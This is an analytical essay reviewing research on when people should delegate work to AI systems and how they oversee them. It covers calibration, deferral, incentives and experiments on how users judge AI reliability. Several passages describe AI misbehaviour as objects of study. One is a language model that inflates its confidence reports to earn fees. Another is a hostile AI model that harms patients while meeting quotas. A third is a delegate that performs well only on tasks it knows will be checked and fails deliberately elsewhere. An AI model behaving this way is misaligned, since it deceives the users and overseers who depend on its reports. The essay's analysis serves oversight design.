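A delegate can flag its weak cases only by features it can observe. Suppose an AI diagnoses 85% of patients correctly. A doctor correctly diagnoses 98% of the patients she has known for years and 62% of the rest, and each group is half of her practice. If nothing in the records shows which patients she knows well, the AI can go only by her average of 80%, so it never defers and overall accuracy is 85%. If the doctor sorts the patients instead, she keeps those she knows, hands over the others and raises overall accuracy to 91.5%.

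Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove a general version of this limit. The part of the system that decides who answers must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where each party is better. This requirement becomes harder to meet as the human's expertise grows, and it may be impossible if she relies on information the system cannot observe. That information is often the main reason for keeping her on the team, so self-flagging can fail in the cases where her help is most valuable.

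Letting her do the sorting solves that problem, but she can't see everything that affects the machine. Greenwood and colleagues' user doesn't know the market data, and the doctor may not notice that a scan is of a type the AI handles badly. To sort better, either party must know more about when the other is right. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this has a limit, because if assigning cases required a full description of how both parties behave, the system assigning them could make the predictions itself, and there would be no need for a team.

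## Theory: delegates and overseers with private knowledge and their own interests

The second assistant sorts the work for the owner when he hands back the invoices, provided he is honest about where he is weak. He has less reason to be honest if she pays him by the task. He may also disagree with her about which decisions are good. She could appoint an overseer, but then she would depend on the overseer's effort, and checking is tedious.

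### A delegate who knows more but wants something else

The child protection service of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. The service automatically investigates reports above a certain score and leaves the rest to a social worker, who may know things about a family that the algorithm doesn't. The social worker may also investigate too rarely, because investigations take effort. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses this as one of its motivating examples. In the paper, the algorithm belongs to the principal and the delegate is human.

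Xu's model has two states of the world, such as a true or a false report, and two possible actions. The principal first commits to a way of making predictions. Both parties see the prediction, and the principal then either acts on it herself or delegates. If she delegates, the delegate combines the prediction with a private signal and decides. Each party switches actions when the probability of one state passes a threshold, and they disagree when that probability lies between their two thresholds. Xu proves that the principal strictly gains from delegating exactly when the delegate's signal can move his belief either above both thresholds or below both. His choice then depends on what he learns, and she would agree with it in either case.

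Suppose the owner gains 1 from signing a good contract, loses 1 from signing a bad one and gets nothing if she refuses. She would sign any contract that is more likely to be good than bad. Her assistant fears blame and signs only if he is at least 70% sure the contract is good. An algorithm puts that chance at 80%, so both would sign, and the owner gets 0.6 on average. Now suppose the assistant looks into the contract privately and reaches the right conclusion with probability *k*.

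If *k* is below about 63%, even an unfavourable finding leaves him more than 70% sure, so he signs anyway and she still gets 0.6. Above that level, he refuses after an unfavourable finding, and delegating gives her *k* − 0.2. Her payoff from delegating therefore drops from 0.6 to 0.43 at that level and doesn't return to 0.6 until *k* reaches 80%. Between the two levels, his findings are accurate enough to change his decision but not accurate enough to offset the harm from his excessive caution. Xu proves that a better-informed delegate can make the principal worse off only if she has to delegate, and never if she can always decide for herself.

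The drop affects the comparison between uniform and uneven delegates. An assistant who is right about 75% of contracts of every kind gives the owner 0.55 if he decides. One who is right about 90% of one half and 60% of the other has the same average, but gives her 0.65 even if she delegates everything. He knows too little about the second half to overrule the algorithm, so his caution does no harm there. If his rates were 85% and 65%, delegating everything would give her only 0.55, and she would have to take back the second half to get 0.625. When a principal cannot sort the work, a biased delegate can therefore do more harm where he knows a little than where he is ignorant.

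Xu concludes that, for some predictions, requiring a human to make the final decision leaves the principal worse off than acting on the algorithm alone. The principal may also do better with an algorithm that is deliberately less informative in one direction, so that a reluctant delegate is just willing to act when his own evidence is favourable.

### Confidence reports from a delegate that earns a fee

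In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal and colleagues drop the disagreement about good decisions, so the AI agent's only motive to misreport its confidence is its fee. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic. She also doesn't know its ability, which determines how often it gets tasks it is likely to do well. Over two rounds, she revises her opinion of its honesty and ability together, using its reports and the results of any task she delegated.

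Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic agent would then exaggerate, because doing so would not damage its reputation.

The earlier example of the software engineer, whose threshold for delegating was 80%, shows how this affects an uneven delegate. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on six tasks in ten and a 50% chance on the others. Its average is 74%, so she would never use a uniform agent with the same average. But if she knows that the uneven agent is honest, she delegates the six tasks it is good at, does the other four herself, and gets an average of 76 a task, compared with 70 if she does everything herself.

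In the last round, however, a strategic agent reports high confidence on every task. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent is honest, a confident report implies an 84% chance of success, so she still delegates after one but gets only 73 a task. If she puts the chance of honesty at 50%, a confident report implies a chance of success of exactly 80%, and she gains nothing by delegating. Below 50%, she stops delegating. If she is sure that the agent is strategic, she learns nothing from its reports, and it is worth no more to her than the uniform agent.

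In the first round, a strategic agent also considers its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to use it again even after a failure, it always exaggerates. If it would earn the second fee only after a success, it always exaggerates when the weight it puts on the current fee, relative to the next one, exceeds the chance that an overconfident report ends in failure. A more patient agent exaggerates only some of the time. Understating confidence is an equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely strategic than honest, and even then the agent also exaggerates on some of its weak tasks.

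Arghal and colleagues then had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success. Averaged over 100 combinations of user beliefs and agent patience, it reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to do well and on 56% of those it was likely to fail. It exaggerated less than the theory predicted. Where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate every time, the model did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

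They also tested it on multiple-choice mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when they simply asked for its confidence, and by 19 points when it stood to earn fees. The more serious change for a selective user was that its confidence became a weaker guide to which answers were right. Average confidence was 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones when they simply asked, but only 14 points higher when it stood to earn fees.

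A user who knew that all reports were 10 points too high could subtract 10, but she can't tell apart cases that now get the same report. Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who took the model's reports in the first experiment at face value would lose 68% of the gains she could get from an honest agent. Even a user who knew exactly how the model misreported could recover only 29% of that loss. Greater ability reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, the loss is 562% of the potential gains when no agent is able and 36% when all are.

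### A delegate that only offers to continue

A delegate may report even less than a confidence level. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) models an AI that reports only whether it is willing to continue with a task. A provider sells products that differ in price, in how much of a task the AI may do on its own, and in how rich an interface they offer for instructing and supervising the AI. The user privately knows how much she values delegation and chooses a product. The AI privately knows how reliable it is on the task. It sees her choice, draws conclusions about her from it, and either stops or offers to continue. If it offers, she decides how much of the work to delegate, up to the product's limit.

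If she keeps the work, she gets 1. If she delegates it, she gets *x*, the value of perfect delegated work to her, minus the AI's expected error. She therefore wants the AI to take on only tasks where its expected error is below *x* − 1. The AI's payoff depends on the quality of its work but not on the 1 that she gives up, so it offers to continue whenever its expected error is below *x*. She cannot tell which of these offers meet her stricter threshold, so she has to judge them all together.

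The rows below compare three AIs with the same average error when *x* is 2 and the work consists of two equally common kinds of task.

| Expected error on the two kinds of task | Tasks the AI offers to do | User's gain from delegation | Gain if the AI also counted what she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.1 | both | 0 (she declines) | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.7 | both | 0 (she declines) | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and 2.1 | only the first | 0.45 | 0.45 |

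The moderately uneven AI is useless to her because it also offers to do tasks it is weak at, so its offers aren't worth accepting on average. As with the cautious assistant, a severe weakness does less harm than a mild one, because the most uneven AI is so bad at its weak tasks that it turns them down, which separates them from the tasks she should delegate.

A richer interface can undo this sorting. In Caro-Burnett's model, an interface twice as rich halves every expected error. The AI in the last row would then have errors of 0.05 and 1.05 and would start offering to do both kinds of task. Her gain would still be 0.45, because her loss on the second kind would cancel her extra gain on the first.

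The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions about how users and AI reliability vary, the provider profits most by giving users who value delegation more both a richer interface and more autonomy. These users gain more from each, and the more they delegate, the more they benefit from accurate work. Users who value delegation least may get no autonomous product at all. The provider may limit autonomy in cheaper products even if the AI would accept every task, because a generous cheap product would draw customers away from the expensive one, so a product's limits don't reliably show where the AI is weak.

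Caro-Burnett suggests giving the AI credit for referring work back. For example, a hospital could credit an AI that reviews insurance claims when it refers back a claim that a human reviewer would handle better. If the credit equals what the user gets by keeping the work, the AI applies the user's threshold, as in the last column of the table. The hospital would need to know how well its reviewers handle each kind of claim, just as learning to defer requires data on the expert.

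### Trusting a delegate with everything

Delegates may have aims that no fee or credit would correct. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* asks what a principal would have to believe about a delegate to trust it whatever the decision. According to earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues, if the two share the same aims, she must trust its beliefs completely. This means that whenever she learns that the delegate expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* herself.

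If their aims may differ, the requirement is stricter. Once she learns what the delegate believes and wants, she has to agree with its ranking of every pair of options. The set of possible decisions is so rich that any disagreement would affect at least one of them, and she would rather make that decision herself. A delegate with a known weak spot fails this test even if it is perfectly loyal. The owner knows that the second assistant misjudges invoices, so she would not want to leave some invoice decisions to him.

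When the range of decisions is narrower, the principal can disagree with the delegate's probabilities and still have reason to let it decide. Suppose the only decisions are bets on whether it will rain. The delegate thinks rain is either 60% or 40% likely, and the principal is sure that it always favors the right outcome but with too little confidence. She should let it choose her bets, because it never accepts a bad one that she would have refused on her own. Once she heard "60%", though, she would accept some bets that it turns down.

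A delegate with different aims is worth using only if its better information outweighs that difference. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it. If she decides herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. If he shared her aims, his decisions would earn her 2.33 on average. But he values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability, which reduces her average to about 1.92. She should therefore keep the decision, though he would be worth using if their aims differed less.

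The delegate's access to other opportunities can matter more than its aims. In another example, Bob can open two good boxes that Alice can't reach. The average box is worth 1.9 with Bob and 0.67 without him. Alice would gain from delegating even if Bob kept a fee of 1 each time.

### Planning for the best and the worst

These examples assume that Alice knows how Bob's aims might differ from hers and how likely each possibility is. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who cannot assign probabilities to an AI's possible aims. The designer must decide who receives a treatment that is worth 1 to each patient it helps and −1 to each it harms. She knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which patients. The AI may want what she wants or the exact opposite.

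As safeguards, she first fixes the share of each group that the AI must treat and limits how much the AI's information can reveal about who would benefit. The AI, which knows how that information relates to benefit, then chooses which patients fill each group's quota. She evaluates each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst possible results.

Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment and she tells the AI to treat 4/9 of it. If she doesn't limit its information, a friendly AI treats exactly those who would benefit, and she gets 4/9. A hostile AI treats only people who won't benefit, and she gets −4/9. She can't improve this tradeoff with quotas alone. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when the AI's information is unrestricted, each unit she gains in the best case lowers her worst-case payoff by one unit.

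Now suppose she gives the AI only information that never puts a patient's chance of benefiting below one third, and tells it to treat a sixth of the group. The best case is worth 1/6 and the worst case −1/18. If she puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case, this plan is worth 1/36 to her, compared with −1/9 for the unrestricted plan and 0 for treating nobody. The best restriction is one-sided. In a group that mostly won't benefit, it lets the AI learn who would clearly be helped but limits what it can learn about who would clearly be harmed.

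Their second main result is that she should delegate first in the groups where the treatment is closest to an even bet, because there she can guarantee a higher minimum result even if the AI is hostile. In their example, the treatment benefits 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 7/10 of those aged 40 to 75 and 1/10 of those over 75. As she becomes more cautious, she takes back decisions for the oldest group first, then the middle one and finally the youngest.

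This order does not depend on where the AI is strong. A principal with a loyal but uneven delegate should hand over the tasks it does well. But if she knows nothing about its goals, its skill at a task is also its capacity to do harm there, so she has to choose using what she knows about the tasks themselves.

### When a delegate can choose where to fail

A hostile AI that has to treat 4/9 of a group treats exactly 4/9, so an audit of the totals wouldn't distinguish it from a friendly one. Any record that covers only part of the work has the same problem. A principal usually assumes that the tasks she has checked are representative of the rest, which is reasonable if the delegate fails by accident or can't tell which tasks she will check. A delegate that fails deliberately and knows which tasks those are can do them well and fail on the others.

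Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant is a cheat who deliberately mishandles one task in ten, perhaps to send business to a friend. An honest assistant makes accidental mistakes on 2% of tasks. The owner checks 50 tasks and finds no mistakes. If she chose them at random and in secret, an honest assistant had a 36% chance of passing and a cheat had a 0.5% chance, so her suspicion should fall from 10% to about 0.2%. If the assistant knew which tasks she would check, a cheat would have taken special care over them and been certain to pass. The same result should then raise her suspicion to 23%.

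Secret checks are therefore far more useful than announced ones, but they can still miss rare cheating. A cheat who mishandles only one task in 500 has a 90% chance of passing 50 random checks, and he can still do a lot of damage if he picks the most valuable tasks. Gans recommends judging uneven systems by their results on each type of task, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a cheat can fail on the unchecked tasks within each type.

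An uneven delegate can also hide deliberate errors more easily. The owner expects the second assistant to get 42% of invoices and contracts wrong, so a few extra errors wouldn't stand out. She would have to check several times as many invoices as letters to notice the same increase in his error rate. Taking back the work he does badly removes this opportunity, so selective use does more than improve accuracy.

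### Overseers who work less when the AI is better

The owner might hire someone to work alongside the delegate and catch its mistakes. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows that a better AI can make that person less useful. In the paper's model, a principal wants to find the best of several projects. The AI has probability *E* of identifying the one she prefers, at no further cost. A human employee has probability *e* of learning what the projects are worth, and raising *e* takes effort. The principal first decides who has the final say. The employee then chooses his effort, the party without the final say reports its findings, and the other party picks a project.

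If the AI has the final say, the employee's findings matter only when the AI has found nothing, so he works less as the AI improves. If the employee has the final say, he works at least as hard but picks the project he likes best, so the principal has to weigh the employee's effort against his bias.

In one version of the model, the employee's effort under AI authority is 1 − *E*. Suppose his favourite project is worth 80% as much to the principal as her own favourite. As a share of the value of the best project, her payoff is then

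*E* + 0.8(1 − *E*)².

The principal's payoff is 0.80 without an AI and 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5% of the time. She is better off with an AI only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time. In the range where her payoff falls as the AI improves, she would choose a less reliable AI over a more reliable one. Athey and colleagues prove that she always prefers the better AI if the employee's aims are far enough from hers, or if his effort hardly responds to the AI's quality. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI for cases where the employee has the final say. The principal biases its suggestions towards projects he dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid relying on them.

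The formula is convex in *E*, so here too an uneven AI can be worth more than a uniform one. With an AI that succeeds half the time on every task, the principal gets 0.70. Suppose another AI always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. If the employee can tell the two halves apart, he works only on the tasks the AI can't do, and the principal gets 0.90. If he can't, he makes the same moderate effort on every task, and she gets 0.70 again. She can therefore keep him working without making the AI worse on every task, as long as he knows where it fails.

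### Workers who decide whether to check

In many workplaces the person who oversees the AI also decides whether to use it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses what share of her tasks to delegate and how carefully to check the results. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. Her employer sees only the outcomes, and a failure costs it more than it costs her. Let *p<sub>w</sub>* and *p<sub>a</sub>* be the worker's and the AI's chances of success, and let φ be the share of the AI's errors that she catches. A delegated task then succeeds with probability

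*p<sub>a</sub>* + (1 − *p<sub>a</sub>*)φ*p<sub>w</sub>*.

Her payoff is linear in the share she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing. She therefore works in one of three ways: doing everything herself, delegating with checks, or delegating without checks. A small change in the AI or in her skill at checking can switch her abruptly from one to another.

Huang and colleagues use an example in which a worker is right 75% of the time and the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to her and 26 to her employer. Suppose doing a task takes effort worth 1 to her and she can't spot the AI's errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she would lose 1.4 per task by delegating, which is more than the effort she would save, so she does the work herself. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss falls to 0.7 and she delegates everything. Success then falls from 75% to 70%. Her employer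 bears 30% of the burden of her effort, perhaps through pay, and is worse off by 1 per task even after that saving. The better AI has made the results worse, although the worker judged it correctly and acted rationally. A colleague who catches 60% of the AI's errors would raise success to 83.5% with the same system.

Uneven performance can correct the worker's incentives. If the AI is right on 90% of one kind of task and 50% of another, it averages 70%. A worker who can tell the two kinds apart delegates only the first, because failing half the time on the second would hurt her too. Success rises to 82.5% without any checking. If she can't tell them apart, she delegates both and gets 70%, as with the uniform AI. Huang and colleagues also average their own results over tasks of different difficulty and find the same general patterns, including the loss of quality among workers who are poor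 at checking.

They illustrate how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 45% of cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 37%. This resembles rational over-delegation, but one clinician is too few to test the model. One remedy they consider is to reward checking directly, which is possible only if the employer can observe it.

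Gans points out that people who adopt an unevenly reliable AI may delegate tasks it does badly and keep tasks it does well. In his account the main cause is that users don't know where the AI is reliable, but his formulas also cover the case where they know and don't care enough. The regular AI (the bridge with 5-metre spans) and the irregular one (the bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres) were both worth 0.24 to a calibrated user with a tolerance of 1. If an employee gets the full benefit of using the AI but bears only half the loss from its errors, her tolerance is 2, and she uses the AI on every task even though she can see where it is weak. Her employer's payoff then falls to 0.17 with the regular AI and to −0.13 with the irregular one. An organisation that can't align its overseers' interests with its own may therefore prefer the more regular system.

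### Losing the ability to do without the delegate

An overseer's incentives affect what she does today. What she delegates today can also affect how well she does the work later, and therefore how good the principal's fallback is. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* models a person whose skill, θ, grows with practice and declines with disuse. She delegates a share *p* of her tasks to an AI of skill θ<sub>*a*</sub>, and relies on it more whenever it outperforms her. With losses equal to the squared shortfall from perfect skill, the two quantities change over time according to

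dθ/d*t* = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ],

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ<sub>*a*</sub>)²],

where Δ is the strength of the decline from disuse and κ is the speed at which she adjusts her reliance.

If she always delegated the same share, her skill would settle at one level. When her reliance responds to results, she either ends up highly skilled and delegates nothing, or loses her skill and delegates everything, depending on her starting point. A boundary separates the two sets of starting points, so two people who begin almost alike can end up far apart. A person with little skill can cross the boundary by delegating only modestly.

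When the AI is more skilled, more starting points lead to the loss of skill, and delegation looks beneficial for longer. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first, but the paper proves that she eventually does worse than if she had never had access to it. This conclusion assumes that practice alone would in time make her perfect, and therefore better than any AI. The model is less informative about whether delegation lowers performance on tasks where AI systems outperform the best people. The loss of skill would still matter on those tasks when the system is unavailable or when somebody has to check it.

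In the paper's extension to a jagged AI, whose skill varies randomly from task to task, the AI behaves like a uniform one with an effective skill given by

(1 − θ<sub>eff</sub>)² = E[(1 − *s*)²],

where *s* is its skill on a task. An AI with a skill of 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.3 on the rest averages 0.6, but its effective skill is only 0.5, because large shortfalls count disproportionately. It therefore tempts her less than a uniform AI with a skill of 0.6, and more starting points lead to high skill. If the two AIs had the same average loss, the jaggedness would make no difference at all.

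In the extension, she can't sort her tasks by how well the AI does them. Suppose instead that she can, that practice at one kind of task doesn't improve her skill at the other, and that the same equations apply to each kind separately. She starts with a skill of 0.6 at both kinds, delegates a fifth of each, and loses skill at a rate of Δ = 2. Without sorting, she would go back to doing everything herself, even the tasks the AI is good at. With sorting, she ends up delegating all of the tasks at which the AI has a skill of 0.9 and becomes highly skilled at the others. Selective use thus preserves her ability to do the tasks where the AI is weak, while her skill decays where the AI is strong. This works well unless an update makes the AI worse at tasks she no longer knows how to do.

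The paper also considers adding a small inconvenience to each delegated task, such as an extra step before the AI will answer. If the inconvenience has size λ, she adjusts her reliance as though the AI's squared loss were higher by λ. With λ at 0.11, she relies on an AI with a skill of 0.5 no more than she would on one with a skill of 0.4 and no added inconvenience. A principal who wants people to keep practising can therefore get much of the effect of a weaker AI while the better one still does the tasks they delegate.

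## Experiments: can people tell where a delegate is good?

The theory mostly takes a principal's ability to sort her tasks as given, although the trading firm's owner must sort more than 67.5% of hers correctly for the second assistant to be the better choice. Experiments have tested whether people can do this. Participants typically watch an AI system succeed and fail, then decide when to rely on it or estimate how well it will do next.

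### Learning where one system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, play a game in which they checked objects on an assembly line for defects. An AI called Marvin advised them, and they had no way of judging the objects themselves. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's verdict or pressed a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, while computing earned nothing. A worker should therefore accept only when Marvin has more than an 80% chance of being right.

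Marvin's mistakes followed a rule based on visible features such as size, shape and colour. In one version, Marvin failed only on small circles. One worker learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45 and eventually worked out the whole rule.

Workers earned more when the rule had one part, such as "red squares", than when it had two, such as "red squares or small circles". They earned less when the objects had more features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Each condition had only 25 workers. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, so the results probably overstate how well workers in general learn.

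How consistently Marvin's errors followed the rule also affected workers' choices. In three conditions, Marvin never failed on objects outside the rule, and failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of those that fitted it. The share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100% during the game, although less consistent errors made workers slower to trust good advice. In a fourth condition, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%.

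The fourth condition is the most like ordinary work, but it gave workers little reason to learn. If Marvin is right about 85% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its verdict on one of them earns an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents if it is always right about them. A worker who pressed the button every time gave up little money, so weak incentives may explain part of the result.

A principal needs a delegate whose failures are both consistent and easy to describe. The experiment also separates these two properties, which a statistic such as the intraclass correlation does not. A delegate that always fails on the same tasks has a correlation of 1 even if the rule behind its failures is too complicated for anyone to learn.

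### Generalising from one answer to another

Users of a general-purpose system face a harder problem than Marvin's, because they have to judge how it will do on kinds of task they have not tried it on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements of this sort. A respondent estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

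For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer didn't change what people expected of the second. Vafa and colleagues therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's minds, and trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when this would happen. According to its predictions, people are more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one.

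People who generalise badly can get worse results from a better model. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may correctly restrict the first model to arithmetic but conclude that the second can do all three. If she has equal amounts of all three kinds of problem, the second model fails on a third of the work she gives it, while the first never fails.

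To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate how likely people would think each of eight models was to answer correctly, then compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers. If people put the chance of a right answer at *b*, a model scores *b* when it is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The weight α corresponds to a user who relies on a model only when her confidence exceeds α/(1 + α). With a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the much smaller Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. With a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes do serious harm.

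The reversal is small, however. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so a model's score is close to people's average doubt about it on the questions it gets wrong. On those questions, people would put every model's chance of being right at a little over 60%, with GPT-4 only one or two points above Alpaca. Making fewer mistakes also barely raises GPT-4's score. Nobody in the study delegated anything, and all eight models are now old.

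The study is better evidence that a model can succeed at some instances of what people regard as a single kind of task and fail at others. Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked the positions of three players in one puzzle about a soccer match but failed on an almost identical puzzle.

### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

People often assume that what is hard for humans is hard for an AI. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested this assumption with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The version of ChatGPT available in August 2023 solved 82% of them, and did about as well on the problems most people got wrong as on those nearly everyone got right.

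The 911 participants who predicted its performance instead put its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. They also lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. Both patterns would make sense for a human test-taker, because someone who fails an easy problem will probably fail the hard ones too.

This assumption leads people towards blind use. If an AI beats humans at one of two kinds of task, a person who makes the assumption infers that it has more ability than they do, and so must beat them at the other kind too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who assumes this completely ends up using the AI for both kinds or neither, however many results she sees.

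They tested the prediction on 117 people who had to divide mathematics problems between humans and an AI. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Here the AI is the uniform performer, but the best policy is still to divide the work. Each problem had a coloured border showing its type. After 60 practice decisions with feedback, the participants chose who would do each type from then on.

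| How the experimenters presented the AI | Chose correctly (AI for hard problems only) | Gave the AI everything |
|---|---|---|
| As "Morgan", with human-like features | 55% | 34% |
| As a "black box" | 73% | 15% |

An earlier sample of 309 people had not learned which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. The black-box presentation again reduced the share who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the share who chose correctly, apparently because many participants misjudged which type of problem people find harder.

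The correct division gets 72% of the problems right, compared with 66% if the AI does everything and about 50% if humans do everything. Based on the shares in the table, participants' choices would get an average of about 67% right with Morgan and 68% with the black box. Most participants chose correctly, but the group achieved only a small part of the possible gain because the few who gave the hard problems to humans each lost far more than a correct choice gained.

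Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its failures. Half saw failures that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated equally useless. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the humanlike failures chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Most of Dewey's answers are very useful, so bizarre failures may stop people from giving an uneven delegate work that it would have done well.

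Current systems are far better at mathematics than ChatGPT was in 2023, but the finding about people still matters wherever the tasks that are hard for an AI differ from those that are hard for humans. Assuming that the same tasks are hard for both is a useful shortcut when it's true.

### One impression for every task

People also tend to see an AI as more uniform than it is. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 workers to answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers guessed how many questions an AI, or another person, had got right, and earned a bonus for accurate guesses. Kelly and colleagues matched the AI systems to the people topic by topic, so both were about equally uneven.

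The workers nevertheless expected an AI's abilities to be more alike across topics than a person's. When a weak AI did worse than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two where their estimates were already too low. By the last of the four rounds, they had noticed some differences between topics, but their estimates were still too close to the overall average.

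People can underestimate the differences and still sort tasks correctly. Suppose the owner knows the second assistant's average of 78% but perceives only half of the difference between his 98% and his 58%, so that she expects 88% and 68%. She still sorts every task correctly, because her own 75% falls between them. She goes wrong only if she perceives less than 15% of the difference, because she then expects him to beat her at everything. The bias Kelly and colleagues found does more harm when the delegate is only slightly worse than the fallback on his weak tasks.

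*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's impressions of an AI carry over from one task to the next. In the experiment, 240 people used a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes's rule required.

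Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task is often good at another, and a sensible user would take that into account. The slow revision is more clearly a mistake. Together, the two tendencies make task order matter. If the owner had seen the second assistant's letters first, she might rely on his invoices for longer than she should.

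### Asking the system itself

A user could avoid much of this learning if the system showed her an estimate of its chance of success on each task. Sorting tasks by this estimate depends on discrimination, which is how well the estimates separate successes from failures. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for perfect discrimination.

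In one of the broader tests, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked language models to estimate their chances on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, a model was offered nine contracts in a row, and it earned a dollar for each accepted contract that succeeded and lost a dollar for each that failed. It could complete half of them, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, while perfect judgment would have earned 50 cents per contract offered. Some models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, earned more as they saw their own results, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly improved at telling good contracts from bad ones. Barkan and colleagues found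 that every model's decisions were roughly rational given its estimates of its chances of success, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success once before the work, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after seeing the finished solution.

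| Model | Actual success rate | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the solution did not help, perhaps because plausible-looking answers raised the reviewer's estimates. But with only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered its estimates about equally for good and bad solutions, so Kaddour and colleagues could correct the overconfidence better with a simple statistical adjustment. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on bad solutions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

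A second opinion from another company's model would not have helped much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began about whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

Overconfidence persists in later models but varies widely. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) compares models on tasks they do by typing commands into a terminal. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

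Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent rewarded for matching its stated confidence to its results. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. A principal who sorts by task mainly needs the first ability.

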